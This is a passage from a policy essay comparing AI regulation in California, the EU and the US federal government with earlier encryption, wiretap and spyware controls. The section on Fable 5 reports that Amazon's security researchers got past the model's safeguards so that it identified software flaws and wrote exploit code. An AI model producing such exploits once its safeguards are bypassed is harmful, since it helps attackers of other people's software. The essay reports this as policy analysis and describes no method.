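SB 53 kept the duties from SB 1047 that the largest companies already mostly met and dropped those that would have given outsiders power over the companies. SB 1047 also allowed much larger fines. For a model that took $100 million of computing to train, they could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, but only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat.

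SB 53 also narrowed what counts as an incident. SB 1047 would have required developers to report the theft of a model's weights if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of catastrophe. Under SB 53, a theft counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. The state may therefore not learn of a theft until someone has been hurt or killed.

SB 53 kept the technical fault that critics had found in the threshold. It still singles out models by computing power, regardless of the setting in which people use them, and exempts the small specialised models that worried Newsom. In one respect it is more likely to become outdated than SB 1047 was. It has no minimum training cost, and the state's technology department only recommends changes to the threshold, whereas SB 1047 would have let an agency make them. The revenue test exempts smaller companies from the heavier duties,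 but they can still become subject to the lighter ones as the threshold ages.

SB 53 kept the faulty threshold but dropped most of the costly duties. Anthropic endorsed it, and the official opponents in September 2025 were eight business associations, with no AI developer among them. This favours the interest explanation, because if technical faults had driven the earlier opposition, frontier developers should have objected to SB 53 on much the same grounds. The list may understate the companies' opposition, since large technology companies belong to several of these associations and can object through them. One of the eight, the Business Software Alliance, had fought the encryption rules in 1996.

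SB 53 also tests a prediction that Leicht made two months after the veto. In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024), he argued that SB 1047 had left behind "a galvanized opposition". He expected its members to be more effective against the next safety bill because they now knew each other and knew which arguments worked. Nine months later, the California Senate gave SB 53 its final approval by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Leicht was wrong if he meant that the opposition would stop California's next bill, but partly right if he meant that it would weaken the bill, because Wiener's new version imposed far fewer duties.

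But this weakening could have happened without anyone losing faith in the legislature, because Wiener had learned what the governor would veto and the companies had learned that they could win. SB 1047 never took effect, so companies could not have learned from it what its regulators were like. Newsom presented the narrower law as a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. A weak first law can limit later ones if they copy it.

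### Two federal rules withdrawn in 2025

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models, defined by the same threshold of 10^26 operations, to share their safety test results with the federal government. To make this binding, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* reports that Republicans and industry saw this as an overreach. That objection concerns the government's authority, so a technically perfect reporting rule would have met it too. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

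The Biden administration's last export rule, which the Trump administration rescinded four months later, covered advanced AI chips and closed model weights. It let close allies buy chips almost freely, blocked sales to China and similar countries, and limited sales to most other countries.

Companies responded to the chip rule largely according to what they sold. Nvidia, which would have lost customers, condemned it. Anthropic, which buys chips and competes with Chinese developers that want them, supported it and suggested tightening some parts. Both companies were responding to the same rule from the same department, so the department's reputation cannot explain why they disagreed. Anthropic's position also matched its stated fear of powerful AI in China, and this case alone doesn't show whether that belief or its commercial interest led it to support the rule.

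Withdrawing the two rules left the government less prepared for what followed. The 2023 order had asked companies to report whether users could trick their models into bypassing safety restrictions, a technique known as jailbreaking. Three years later, there was still no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing office, had a budget of $15 million. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that CAISI needed $84 million a year to do the work Trump's AI plan gave it.

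### Europe's postponed deadlines

The European Union's AI Act became law in August 2024. It presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Since August 2025, developers of such models have had to test them, reduce the risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. A separate part of the Act covers "high-risk" uses of AI, such as sorting job applications or deciding who gets a loan, whatever the size of the model.

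In July 2025 executives of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the Act for two years. They complained that the rules were unclear and overlapped with others. They had a sound practical point about the high-risk rules, because European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards companies were supposed to follow. The Commission refused at first, but that November it proposed delaying most high-risk rules from August 2026 until December 2027 at the latest, and those for AI built into regulated products until August 2028. It did not propose delaying the duties for the most powerful models.

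The largest developers were more accommodating. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral all signed a voluntary code that explained how to meet those duties. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Mistral signed both the code and the letter asking for a pause, which suggests that it wanted more time for some rules and was willing to accept others, but had not turned against the regulator in general.

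Distrust from older European rules may have played some part. The Andreessen Horowitz letter of 2024 warned that Apple and Meta were already withholding AI products from Europe because of its regulations. For Apple, however, the letter cited an article that blamed not the AI Act but Europe's "big tech law", which deals with competition. A company that has had a bad experience with one European law might expect the worst of the next, but it might also withhold a product to put pressure on the regulator. The letter contains no evidence that would show which explanation is right.

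### Eighteen days without two models

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies to voluntarily let the government examine new models before release. A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It also gave a few trusted partners Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, so they could look for weaknesses in their own software.

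The Commerce Department stepped in almost at once with a letter to Anthropic, which a US official confirmed to Bloomberg Government (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using the two models inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged on, so it switched both models off for everyone.

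Amazon's security researchers had set off the dispute by finding a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Rasser (2026) recounts in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the findings to the Treasury secretary. The Commerce Department issued its letter after a scramble of about 24 hours.

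The order looks technically naive. It could not be carried out as written because nobody had built the nationality check it depended on. It also seems to have wrongly assumed that other available models couldn't find the same flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found them too. All eight models that Anthropic tested on the one exploit, including a small and inexpensive one, could reproduce it.

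Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which had reason to play down the problem, though it reported that CAISI's researchers had tested its safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. The government's reasoning is harder to assess because its letter gave no details. *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* (Froman, 2026) lists three competing explanations: the jailbreak, Anthropic's sharing of a powerful version with a South Korean telephone company, and its quarrel with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. If officials acted because of the quarrel, they may have understood the technology well.

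The legal basis was doubtful too. The order relied on the principle that sharing controlled technology with a foreigner counts as exporting it, which had worried Peter Junger in the 1990s. But as Rasser explains, someone who types a question into a model on an American server never receives the model itself. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, filed the first lawsuit against the order, while Anthropic itself complied and negotiated.

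*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an opinion article by Michael Aaron Cody, compares the order with the encryption rules and argues that the government cannot contain software because it travels as a file. That argument fails for models whose weights stay private. Cody argues more convincingly that the order did little to protect the public while it lasted, because anyone who wanted to find the same software flaws could still use GPT-5.5.

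The government began to back down after two weeks. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also refused more harmless programming requests. It also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and a share of its computing power for testing. Bove (2026) described the outcome as a fragile truce in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

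### Asking for formal rules

Anthropic continued to support government oversight of AI even after it lost its best product to a hasty and poorly explained order. On the day of the order, it repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". When the models returned, it asked for "strong regulation" that applied equally to every frontier developer.

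Other companies reached a similar view, although the government had not shut off their models. In late June the White House pressed OpenAI to limit its newest model to about 20 approved partners. Executives at frontier developers then told Politico that this improvised system was worse than anything Biden had proposed, according to The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026). Paul Lekas of the Software and Information Industry Association, whose members include leading AI companies, said there was "a real need for a formal process" and wanted the government to establish one by executive order or law.

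This is the opposite of what the claim predicts. The companies seem to have wanted a law partly because they distrusted the government. An official with no written procedure can stop a release without giving reasons, while a law can require evidence, set deadlines and allow an appeal. Distrust of officials can therefore make regulation more attractive to a company, as long as the regulation binds the officials too. The encryption companies of the 1990s were in a different position, because formal rules already restricted their exports and they could gain most by removing those rules.

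AI companies spend enormous sums on each new model and need to know when they can sell it, so delay and uncertainty had become more expensive than the paperwork they had objected to in 2023. They may also have been choosing their words carefully. An adviser to several frontier developers told Politico that companies felt they were "walking on eggshells", because pushing too hard for clarity could bring export controls or other retaliation. Sam Altman later called OpenAI's negotiations with the government "a very productive process", but he had good reason to be polite regardless of what he thought.

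The companies' preference for a formal process is also weak evidence of how strict a process they would accept. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web, safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already under discussion, because the government would have had to show a court that a catastrophe was imminent before it could block a model.

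### Investors and the 2026 elections

Andreessen Horowitz is the AI investor most likely to hold a grudge from the encryption disputes. Marc Andreessen co-founded Netscape, which had to sell a deliberately weakened browser abroad, and Ben Horowitz worked there. Their firm's letter against SB 1047 mentioned encryption backdoors and the old supercomputer controls.

The letter said much more about money and legal risk, however. It predicted that startups would have to hire expensive lawyers, face new lawsuits and perhaps leave California. The firm had investments in nearly 100 AI companies, including developers of open models. Netscape had also agreed to support the NSA's escrow card in 1995, which doesn't suggest that its founders had come to reject all cooperation.

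Andreessen has given a more recent reason for distrust. In December 2024 he said Biden administration officials had told him that spring that the government would let only a few large companies develop AI and that starting new ones was pointless. This is his own account of a private meeting. If it is accurate, it would make a startup investor distrust the officials' intentions rather than their understanding of the technology. Such a policy would also have directly threatened his firm's business.

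In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others backed a new campaign group, Leading the Future, which began with more than $100 million. The group said it wanted a single national policy instead of a patchwork of state laws, and warned that badly designed rules would slow American companies and help China. The California Chamber of Commerce and Andreessen Horowitz had made the same arguments against SB 1047. Leicht had been right that the opposition would return better organised, though it put its money into elections across the country.

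Transformer, a publication about AI policy, concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly in the November 2026 elections and that groups favouring AI safety did well. It judged that AI decided few races outside some local contests, so the results did not show what voters nationally thought of AI regulation. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and Transformer thought strong AI legislation had become much more likely, although Trump would still have to sign it.

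### Calls to slow down

While investors were paying for campaigns against strict rules, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked for more government involvement. In an open letter of 28 July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, they urged the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI research. The letter came about six weeks after the order against Fable 5, when the government's handling of AI was at its most erratic.

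The employees probably signed the letter because they had become more worried about AI systems that improve other AI systems, a process they could watch at work. Neither distrust nor cost explains the letter well, since the employees had just seen the government make a serious mistake, and many of them own shares in their companies and would lose money if development slowed. The signers were volunteers and may not represent their colleagues, but they show that some people in the industry were willing to accept a costly policy from a government with a poor record.

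The chief executives' motives are harder to judge. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported him. A general slowdown would hurt each company less than a rule that applied to it alone, because its competitors would have to slow down too. David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump, called the detailed plan Amodei published in November "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to protect themselves.

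That charge has some merit, but it doesn't explain the timing, since established companies would have benefited from such protection in 2024 too. The biggest change by September 2026 was in what the models could do. Amodei had warned for years that this moment would come, so his call was consistent with what he had told Newsom about misuse within one to three years.

OpenAI's position on regulation has shifted back and forth. Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in 2023, OpenAI lobbied against SB 1047 in 2024, and Altman supported a slowdown in 2026. A lasting distrust of regulators would not produce that pattern. Cost explains the first two positions fairly well, because speaking in favour of licensing committed OpenAI to nothing, while SB 1047 would have exposed it to audits and lawsuits. Cost alone does not explain Altman's support for a slowdown as well.

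Brockman's position changed the most. On 30 November 2026, fifteen months after he helped to launch Leading the Future, he and Altman published a proposal to limit how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported. Each company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before going further. OpenAI's models had advanced enormously by then. Voters had also elected a Congress much more likely to regulate AI four weeks earlier, so OpenAI may have expected a law and wanted to help write it.

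## Design features that helped later rules win acceptance

The AI companies that asked for a formal process in 2026 wanted clear criteria, deadlines and a way to appeal. American agencies had already used similar features in encryption and surveillance rules that followed failed or discredited attempts. The later rules usually met less resistance, but the government gave something up each time.

### A contest for a new cipher

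In January 1997 NIST announced that it would develop a successor to DES, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). The agency was in a weak position because its support for key escrow had made it look like an opponent of companies that wanted to sell abroad, and some people thought it should leave cryptographic standards to others. Smid, who had managed the Clipper escrow programme and now led the search for the new standard, recalls in *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard* (2021) that after Clipper, any cipher the government designed and tested by itself would have struggled to win acceptance.

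The government had kept Clipper's cipher secret, showing it to only five outside reviewers. For AES, NIST invited anyone to submit a cipher, with its full design, working code and an analysis of known attacks. Entrants had to agree that anyone could use their cipher for free if it won. People at an open workshop proposed the key lengths, 128 and 256 bits, so nobody could accuse officials of keeping keys short on purpose, as critics of DES had done for twenty years.

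NIST received 15 complete entries. In August 1998 the designers presented them to 200 cryptographers, some of whom suggested attacks on the spot. At a second conference, in Rome, NIST asked the audience which ciphers should go through to the next round. Rijndael, by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, got 77 votes in favour and one against, while the Australian LOKI97, which researchers said they could attack, got one in favour and 86 against. NIST chose five finalists. At the last conference, in April 2000, a designer from each finalist team named the rival cipher he liked best. The four designers from the other teams all chose Rijndael, provided that it scrambled the data more times. NIST selected Rijndael that October without making that change.

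The NSA had designed Clipper's cipher, but it raised no objection to the contest and did not enter. If the NSA had found a secret weakness in an entry, NIST might have had to reject the cipher without saying why, and it never worked out how to handle that. According to Smid, officials went ahead and hoped it would not happen. It didn't, but an open contest still requires some trust when one of the experts works in secret.

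NIST's testing programme had approved more than 5,770 products using AES by the time Smid wrote, compared with fewer than 700 using DES over thirty years. Much of the difference must come from the growth of the internet. The NSA also approved AES for classified information in 2003. In *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (2001), Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues expected private companies to use the cipher voluntarily, so its spread shows that companies wanted it, but not that they would have accepted a restriction produced the same way.

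### Outside review after a breach of trust

NIST lost much of this goodwill in September 2013, when newspapers reported, citing Snowden's documents, that the NSA had planted a weakness in one of NIST's standards. The suspect algorithm was Dual EC, the random number generator that RSA had made a default. NIST later acknowledged that it had included Dual EC despite known concerns about its security.

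NIST asked its outside advisory board, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, to investigate, and the board recruited seven experts, including Ronald Rivest, Vint Cerf of Google and Steve Lipner of Microsoft. The experts held two conference calls and a day of meetings at NIST, which had not formally investigated the matter itself. The board's report, *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), advised the agency to hire more cryptographers, hold more open contests and make sure it could reject the NSA's advice. According to Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find* (2014), the experts found that NIST had too little expertise and trusted the NSA too much. A regulator can avoid technical mistakes by borrowing experts from another agency, but it then depends on that agency's motives.

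NIST (2015) had removed Dual EC from its draft standard by the time it answered the board. It promised to publish every comment on its drafts, including the NSA's, unless the law forbade it. It also promised regular reviews of old standards, an appeals procedure and $6 million more for cryptography and related security work. It proposed withdrawing standards including Clipper's, which was still officially in force after 21 years.

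The reforms had limits. People could appeal only if NIST had broken its own procedures, not because they thought a standard was bad. The promise to publish comments covered drafts, so it might not reveal advice the NSA gave privately before a draft was written. The law still required NIST to consult the NSA.

Cryptographers nevertheless kept working with NIST. In 2016 it opened a contest for encryption that could resist quantum computers, and Smid reports that it received 69 acceptable entries the following year. Anthropic and OpenAI are now moving their systems to the standards that resulted. Daniel Bernstein, who had sued the government over Snuffle in 1995, helped design one of the winning schemes. In 2022 he also sued NIST for records of the NSA's part in the contest. He evidently still distrusted the agencies, but the open process allowed him to take part anyway.

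### A review with a deadline

The export rules of January 2000 dealt with a different complaint, that companies could not predict whether or when officials would let them sell a product. The Commerce Department's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (Bureau of Export Administration, 2000) replaced most case-by-case licences with a single technical review of each product. Thirty days after filing a complete request, a company could sell the product to private customers in almost any country, with keys of any length, unless officials told it otherwise. Officials could therefore no longer block a sale by failing to respond. Companies could also appeal the outcome.

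Companies could sell products that the department classified as "retail", meaning widely available, to foreign governments too, but they still needed a licence to sell those governments other products. Developers who published source code without charging a licence fee only had to send officials a copy or its web address. The government kept its ban on exports to seven countries, including Iran and North Korea. It gave up most of its power to keep strong encryption from ordinary foreign customers, but it could still examine many products before export.

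The Bureau of Export Administration's *Public Comments on Encryption Rule* contains the industry's reaction. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry coalition, thanked the administration and said that manufacturers could stop making weaker export versions of many products. The Information Technology Association of America also congratulated the department, but complained that reviews were becoming more complicated and that some retail products waited sixty days or more. The coalition reported that requests had tripled while the department was moving licensing officers to other work. IBM warned that one of the remaining reporting requirements would drive foreign manufacturers to its competitors.

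These complaints were about delay and cost, and the trade groups expected officials to listen. In December 1996 the Business Software Alliance had responded to new export rules by turning to Congress, but the Information Technology Association now thought further progress might make an act of Congress unnecessary. Officials had also promised in the January rule that if the European Union freed its own encryption exports, the United States would make sure American companies did not lose out. The EU did so that spring. In October the department removed the 30-day wait for the EU and eight other countries, so companies could ship there as soon as they had filed a request, according to the Federal Register.

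Later changes also reduced the paperwork. In 2010 the export office, by then called the Bureau of Industry and Security, ended the 30-day wait and twice-yearly sales reports for less sensitive products. In 2021 it dropped most notices about published source code. *Spring Cleaning* (2021), a note by the law firm Goodwin, called these changes well received, and another firm, WSGR, cited the bureau's estimate that companies would send 80 percent fewer notification emails. The paperwork had lasted more than twenty years without a fight like the one over Clipper, surely in part because it rarely stopped a sale.

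The June 2026 order against Anthropic had none of these features. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes the order as a licence requirement. Under the 2000 rules, a company could sell if it heard nothing for 30 days, but Anthropic had to wait until officials changed their minds.

### Rewriting the controls on spyware

The controls on intrusion software began with a clear technical mistake. In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 41 countries that coordinates export controls, agreed to restrict the trade in spyware that governments were using against dissidents. Its members controlled the tools for creating and operating hostile programs, along with the technical knowledge needed to develop them. They left the programs themselves uncontrolled so that a victim could send a copy abroad for analysis without a licence.

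Security researchers need much of the same knowledge as spyware makers. A researcher who finds a flaw in a foreign company's product often writes a short program that exploits it to prove the flaw is real, then explains to the company how the program works. Under the new wording, that explanation could count as exporting controlled technology. Officials had assumed that a definition could separate the spyware trade from the work of people who defend against it.

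The Commerce Department made things worse in May 2015 with a draft rule that required licences for every country except Canada. The draft received almost 300 comments. Google said it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences, partly because its engineers in different countries discuss flaws with one another. Within about two months the department promised a new draft, and in 2016 the government agreed to renegotiate the international text. Katie Moussouris, a security researcher who had criticised the controls, joined the American delegation as a technical expert.

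In December 2017 the Wassenaar countries exempted technical information exchanged to report flaws or respond to attacks. They also narrowed the software control to tools that command or deliver intrusion software. The United States adopted the revised controls in a rule in October 2021. Companies could export most products without a licence, but they still needed one for many sales to foreign governments and to customers in countries such as China and Russia. Microsoft objected that researchers would have to check whether the people they worked with had ties to a government. The Commerce Department kept that requirement, and no campaign like the one in 2015 followed.

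This episode fits the first step of the claim about naive rules better than Clipper does, but it did not lead to lasting resistance. The department published a draft before anyone had to obey it, so companies had to do little more than explain the mistake. The mistake also delayed the government's rule, which took effect more than eight years after the countries had first agreed on the controls. Many of the best-known spyware companies were Italian, German or Israeli, which limited the harm from the American delay. A similar delay in controlling AI systems could matter much more.

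### A wiretap law with limits

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) imposed a greater burden than any of these rules. Telephone companies were replacing old switches with digital equipment, and the FBI feared losing the ability to tap calls. In 1992 it proposed a broad law requiring communications companies to keep their systems open to wiretaps, but nobody in Congress would sponsor it. Congress passed a narrower version in 1994, the same year the government adopted the Clipper standard over the objections of most commenters.

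The 1994 law obliged telephone companies to build equipment that could isolate a suspect's calls and deliver them to investigators with a court order. It also contained several concessions:

- Industry bodies could write the technical standards, and a company that followed them was in compliance. Anyone who thought a standard inadequate could ask the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to change it.
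- Congress authorised $500 million to pay for changes to equipment already in use at the start of 1995.
- Police could not dictate the design of equipment or forbid a company to introduce a new service.
- A company did not have to decrypt a customer's messages unless it had supplied the encryption and held the key.
- Internet services such as email were exempt.

The telephone companies accepted the law but argued for years about what it required. The industry published its standard in December 1997, and the FBI complained that it left out nine capabilities investigators needed. The FCC granted six of them in 1999. The companies challenged that decision in court, which sent four of the six back to the FCC for further consideration, and the FCC restored those four in 2002. The dispute delayed parts of the system well beyond the 1998 deadline. Still, the FCC could settle what the law required,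 and the companies were not trying to abolish it.

The government lost more from the concessions on encryption and the internet as communications moved online. The FCC extended the law to broadband providers and some internet telephone services in 2005, and a court upheld the extension, but the law still did not cover most messaging apps. In February 2016 a federal magistrate in Brooklyn refused to order Apple to unlock a drug dealer's iPhone, partly because Congress had considered such duties in 1994 and had not imposed them on companies like Apple.

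CALEA also shows that an industry can accept a rule despite a serious technical risk, in this case that a built-in wiretapping system attracts intruders. By December 2024, the government had determined that the Chinese-linked hackers who copied wiretap information had breached at least nine telephone companies. It advised senior politicians and officials to use encrypted messaging apps, a kind of service Congress had left out of the law. Officials have not explained in detail how the hackers reached the wiretap information, and poorly maintained network equipment seems to have been a large part of the problem. But without the law, the companies might have had less of this information to steal.

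### Did the later rules simply ask for less?

| Rule | What officials did differently | Response | What the government gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES, 1997–2001 | Let outsiders design and attack the candidates in public | Worldwide voluntary use | Secrecy, control of key length, any escrow |
| NIST reforms, 2014–2015 | Brought in outside reviewers and promised to publish the NSA's comments | Researchers entered later contests, though some remained suspicious | Some of the NSA's private influence |
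| Encryption exports, 2000 | Set a 30-day default and revised the rule after comments | Thanks, with complaints about delay | Power to refuse most commercial sales |
| Intrusion software, 2015–2021 | Published a draft and renegotiated its basis | Strong opposition to the draft, little to the final rule | Broad coverage and several years |
| CALEA, 1994 | Paid for old equipment and let industry write standards | Acceptance, then years of dispute over details | Most internet services, and most power over encryption |

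Nearly every rule in the table was less demanding than what officials had first wanted. AES had no escrow, the 2000 export rules abolished most of what companies had been fighting, and the final intrusion software rule exempted most of the people who had objected to the draft. Under the interest explanation, opposition would have fallen in all these cases even if officials had been as secretive as they were about Clipper.

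A fairer test needs two proposals that placed similar burdens on users but came from different processes. Two attempts to standardise encryption for very small devices, such as sensors, nearly meet that standard. In 2013 the NSA published two such ciphers, Simon and Speck, and asked the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) to adopt them. They were free and fast, they contained no escrow, and their use would have been voluntary. Experts from several allied countries resisted. Reuters reported in 2017 that some cited Dual EC, and Orr Dunkelman, an Israeli delegate, said, "I don't trust the designers." The NSA withdrew the weaker versions, but ISO's encryption experts still rejected the ciphers in 2018. A separate ISO group accepted them for radio tags that year.

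NIST held an open contest for the same kind of encryption. It received 57 entries, chose a design called Ascon in 2023 and published the standard in 2025 without a comparable dispute. Ascon also lets a device check that nobody has altered a message, which Simon and Speck do not do by themselves, so the difference in reception was not entirely due to the process. But cost cannot explain the difference, because all three ciphers were free and optional. This is some of the best evidence for the distrust explanation, since the agency that failed to win approval for Simon and Speck had a bad reputation.

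This evidence supports only part of the claim about naive rules. Dunkelman and others suspected the NSA of hiding a weakness, but nobody thought it was bad at designing ciphers. The objectors were also mostly foreign experts on a standards committee, not companies facing a regulation.

CALEA, the wiretap law, is the most useful case for a rule with real costs. The telephone companies knew about the Clipper dispute when they accepted the law, and the FBI had been one of Clipper's main supporters. Their trust in the government can hardly have improved much during 1994. The money and the limits on what the FBI could demand seem to have mattered more than trust. A good process may decide whether people accept a cheap standard, but in none of these cases did an industry clearly accept an expensive restriction because of a good process when it would otherwise have fought it.

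### Expiry dates, waiting and imperfect bills

Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, apply the worry about early mistakes to AI. They argue that legislators are far more likely to act too soon than too late, and that a bad law tends to survive because companies and agencies organise themselves around it. One of their examples is the ageing computing threshold in bills such as SB 1047. If legislators insist on acting anyway, Dickinson and Frazier suggest three precautions:

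- A sunset clause ends the law on a set date unless legislators renew it.
- A sunrise clause delays the law until conditions are met, such as the agency having staff who can judge a company's safety report.
- A retrospective review makes someone check, by measures chosen in advance, whether the law worked.

The encryption rules show the risk of relying on sunset clauses. The law behind the Commerce Department's export controls expired in August 1994, as the Bureau of Export Administration noted in its January 2000 rule. The President kept the controls in force under emergency powers, and the department took over regulation of most encryption exports in 1996, two years after the law had lapsed. An expiry date can also end a law that has broad support in government and industry. In September 2025, an American law that protected companies when they shared information about cyberattacks lapsed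 during a budget dispute despite such support. Congress revived it temporarily six weeks later.

A sunrise clause would have helped with the EU's high-risk AI rules, which were due to start before the technical standards were ready. But it gives opponents an easy way to stop a law. If a law starts only when an agency has enough experts, a government that dislikes the law can refuse to hire them. A final start date, like the one in the European Commission's proposal to delay the high-risk rules, reduces that risk.

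Dickinson and Frazier doubt that legislators will do the work these precautions require, and would rather leave most AI problems to the courts. Judges can apply existing negligence and product liability law to a new technology, and lawsuits can reveal what went wrong. This works well for frequent harms that a company can pay for, but much less well for a catastrophe, because the court acts after people have died and the damages could exceed the company's assets.

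Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, makes nearly the opposite argument. He is sceptical of most AI regulation and calls the average AI bill "technologically illiterate". But he thinks people who accept that AI could cause mass casualties should support the few bills aimed at that danger, even flawed ones. He was defending the RAISE Act, a New York bill that required the largest developers to write safety plans and take appropriate precautions against disasters. Its critics complained of vague terms and an overstretched attorney general. Salib replied that almost any law has vague terms and limited resources for enforcement, so these objections would defeat every bill. He expected that rejecting good bills would lead to worse laws or none.

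Events have supported Salib only in part. California's rejection of SB 1047 led within a year to SB 53, a weaker bill that became law. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. Salib was right about Congress, which has still not passed a law against catastrophic AI risks.

The disagreement depends partly on how long the better law would take. Suppose an imperfect law prevents one unit of harm a year, and a better law would prevent two units a year for ten years. Suppose also that passing the imperfect law now weakens the better one by a fraction *d*, through distrust or otherwise. If the better law is three years away, the imperfect law prevents 3 units of harm in the meantime but reduces the harm the better law prevents by 20 × *d* units, so it is worth passing if *d* is below 15 percent. If the better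 law is ten years away, that threshold rises to 50 percent.

The numbers are invented, but they show that Dickinson and Frazier have to argue either that early mistakes do a lot of lasting damage or that better laws will come soon, while Salib has to argue that the wait for better laws will be long. Rapid progress in AI strengthens his case because more of the harm could happen during the wait, but it also makes a law written today more likely to become outdated.

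Legislators can avoid some of this choice by putting a rule's purpose and limits in law and leaving the technical details to an agency. The Commerce Department changed its encryption rules twice in 2000 without waiting for Congress. CALEA's exemption for internet services was in the law, so the FCC could only partly work around it. The drawback is that an agency can make mistakes as quickly as it can correct them.

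### Rules written with the industry

Companies usually know more about their products than officials do, so involving them is one way to avoid naive rules, but it also lets them weaken the rules. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) examine how technologies that companies present as protecting the public can also help them avoid or shape the law. They take the idea from Tim Wu, a law professor who wrote in 2003 about file-sharing networks designed to escape copyright liability.

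Yew and Judge describe two ways companies can avoid or influence regulation. A company can use a technology to get out of an existing rule. End-to-end encryption, for example, protects users but also spares a messaging company the expense of answering demands for messages it cannot read. A company can also use a safety practice to influence rules that don't exist yet. In its 2024 letter on SB 1047, Anthropic wrote that the science of testing AI models was so new that legislators should not be too prescriptive too early. OpenAI had also called such tests "nascent" in 2023 and asked the government to help develop them. If officials agree, the companies keep deciding how to test their own models.

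Yew and Judge do not argue that the safety measures are useless, and their examples do not prove that companies adopted them to avoid regulation. The science of testing was in fact immature in 2024. An argument can be correct and still convenient for the company that makes it, so officials need a way to check it that does not depend on the company's motives.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a system that relies heavily on private expertise, in which the government would authorise several private bodies to set and check safety standards. If a developer chose to join one and met its standards, people harmed by a customer's misuse of its models could not sue the developer for damages. Ball would regulate companies instead of individual models, which would keep the rules from going out of date the way many computing thresholds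 did. He points out that models trained to reason at length reached the frontier without crossing many of the thresholds that officials had set.

Developers would probably like this system, since joining would be voluntary and would give them legal protection. The public would give up some of its right to sue, and the threat of lawsuits may be a developer's strongest incentive to prevent misuse. The private bodies would also compete for developers' business, so each would be tempted to offer easier standards than its rivals. Ball includes safeguards against this, and the government could withdraw a body's authorisation. But officials would need enough expertise to notice that a standard was too weak, and NIST's experience with Dual EC shows what can happen when they lack it.

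CALEA dealt with the problem by letting the industry write a standard and giving the FCC the power to change it. The FBI could challenge the standard and the companies could appeal, so neither side could decide it alone. SB 53, by contrast, gives no state agency the power to reject a developer's safety methods as inadequate.

The AES contest guarded against self-serving experts in a different way, by setting them against each other. A team that broke a rival's cipher could publish a paper on it and improve its own chances of winning. OpenAI and Anthropic tried something similar in 2025, when each ran safety tests on the other's models. A contest to design better tests might work too, but it would be harder to judge. Anyone could check an attack on a cipher, whereas experts still disagree about which test results would show that a model is safe. Some tests for dangerous abilities would also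 have to stay secret, since publishing the questions could help people misuse the models or let developers train for the test. Officials would then have to ask people to accept a judgment without seeing the reasons for it, which was the problem NIST had with the NSA in 1997.
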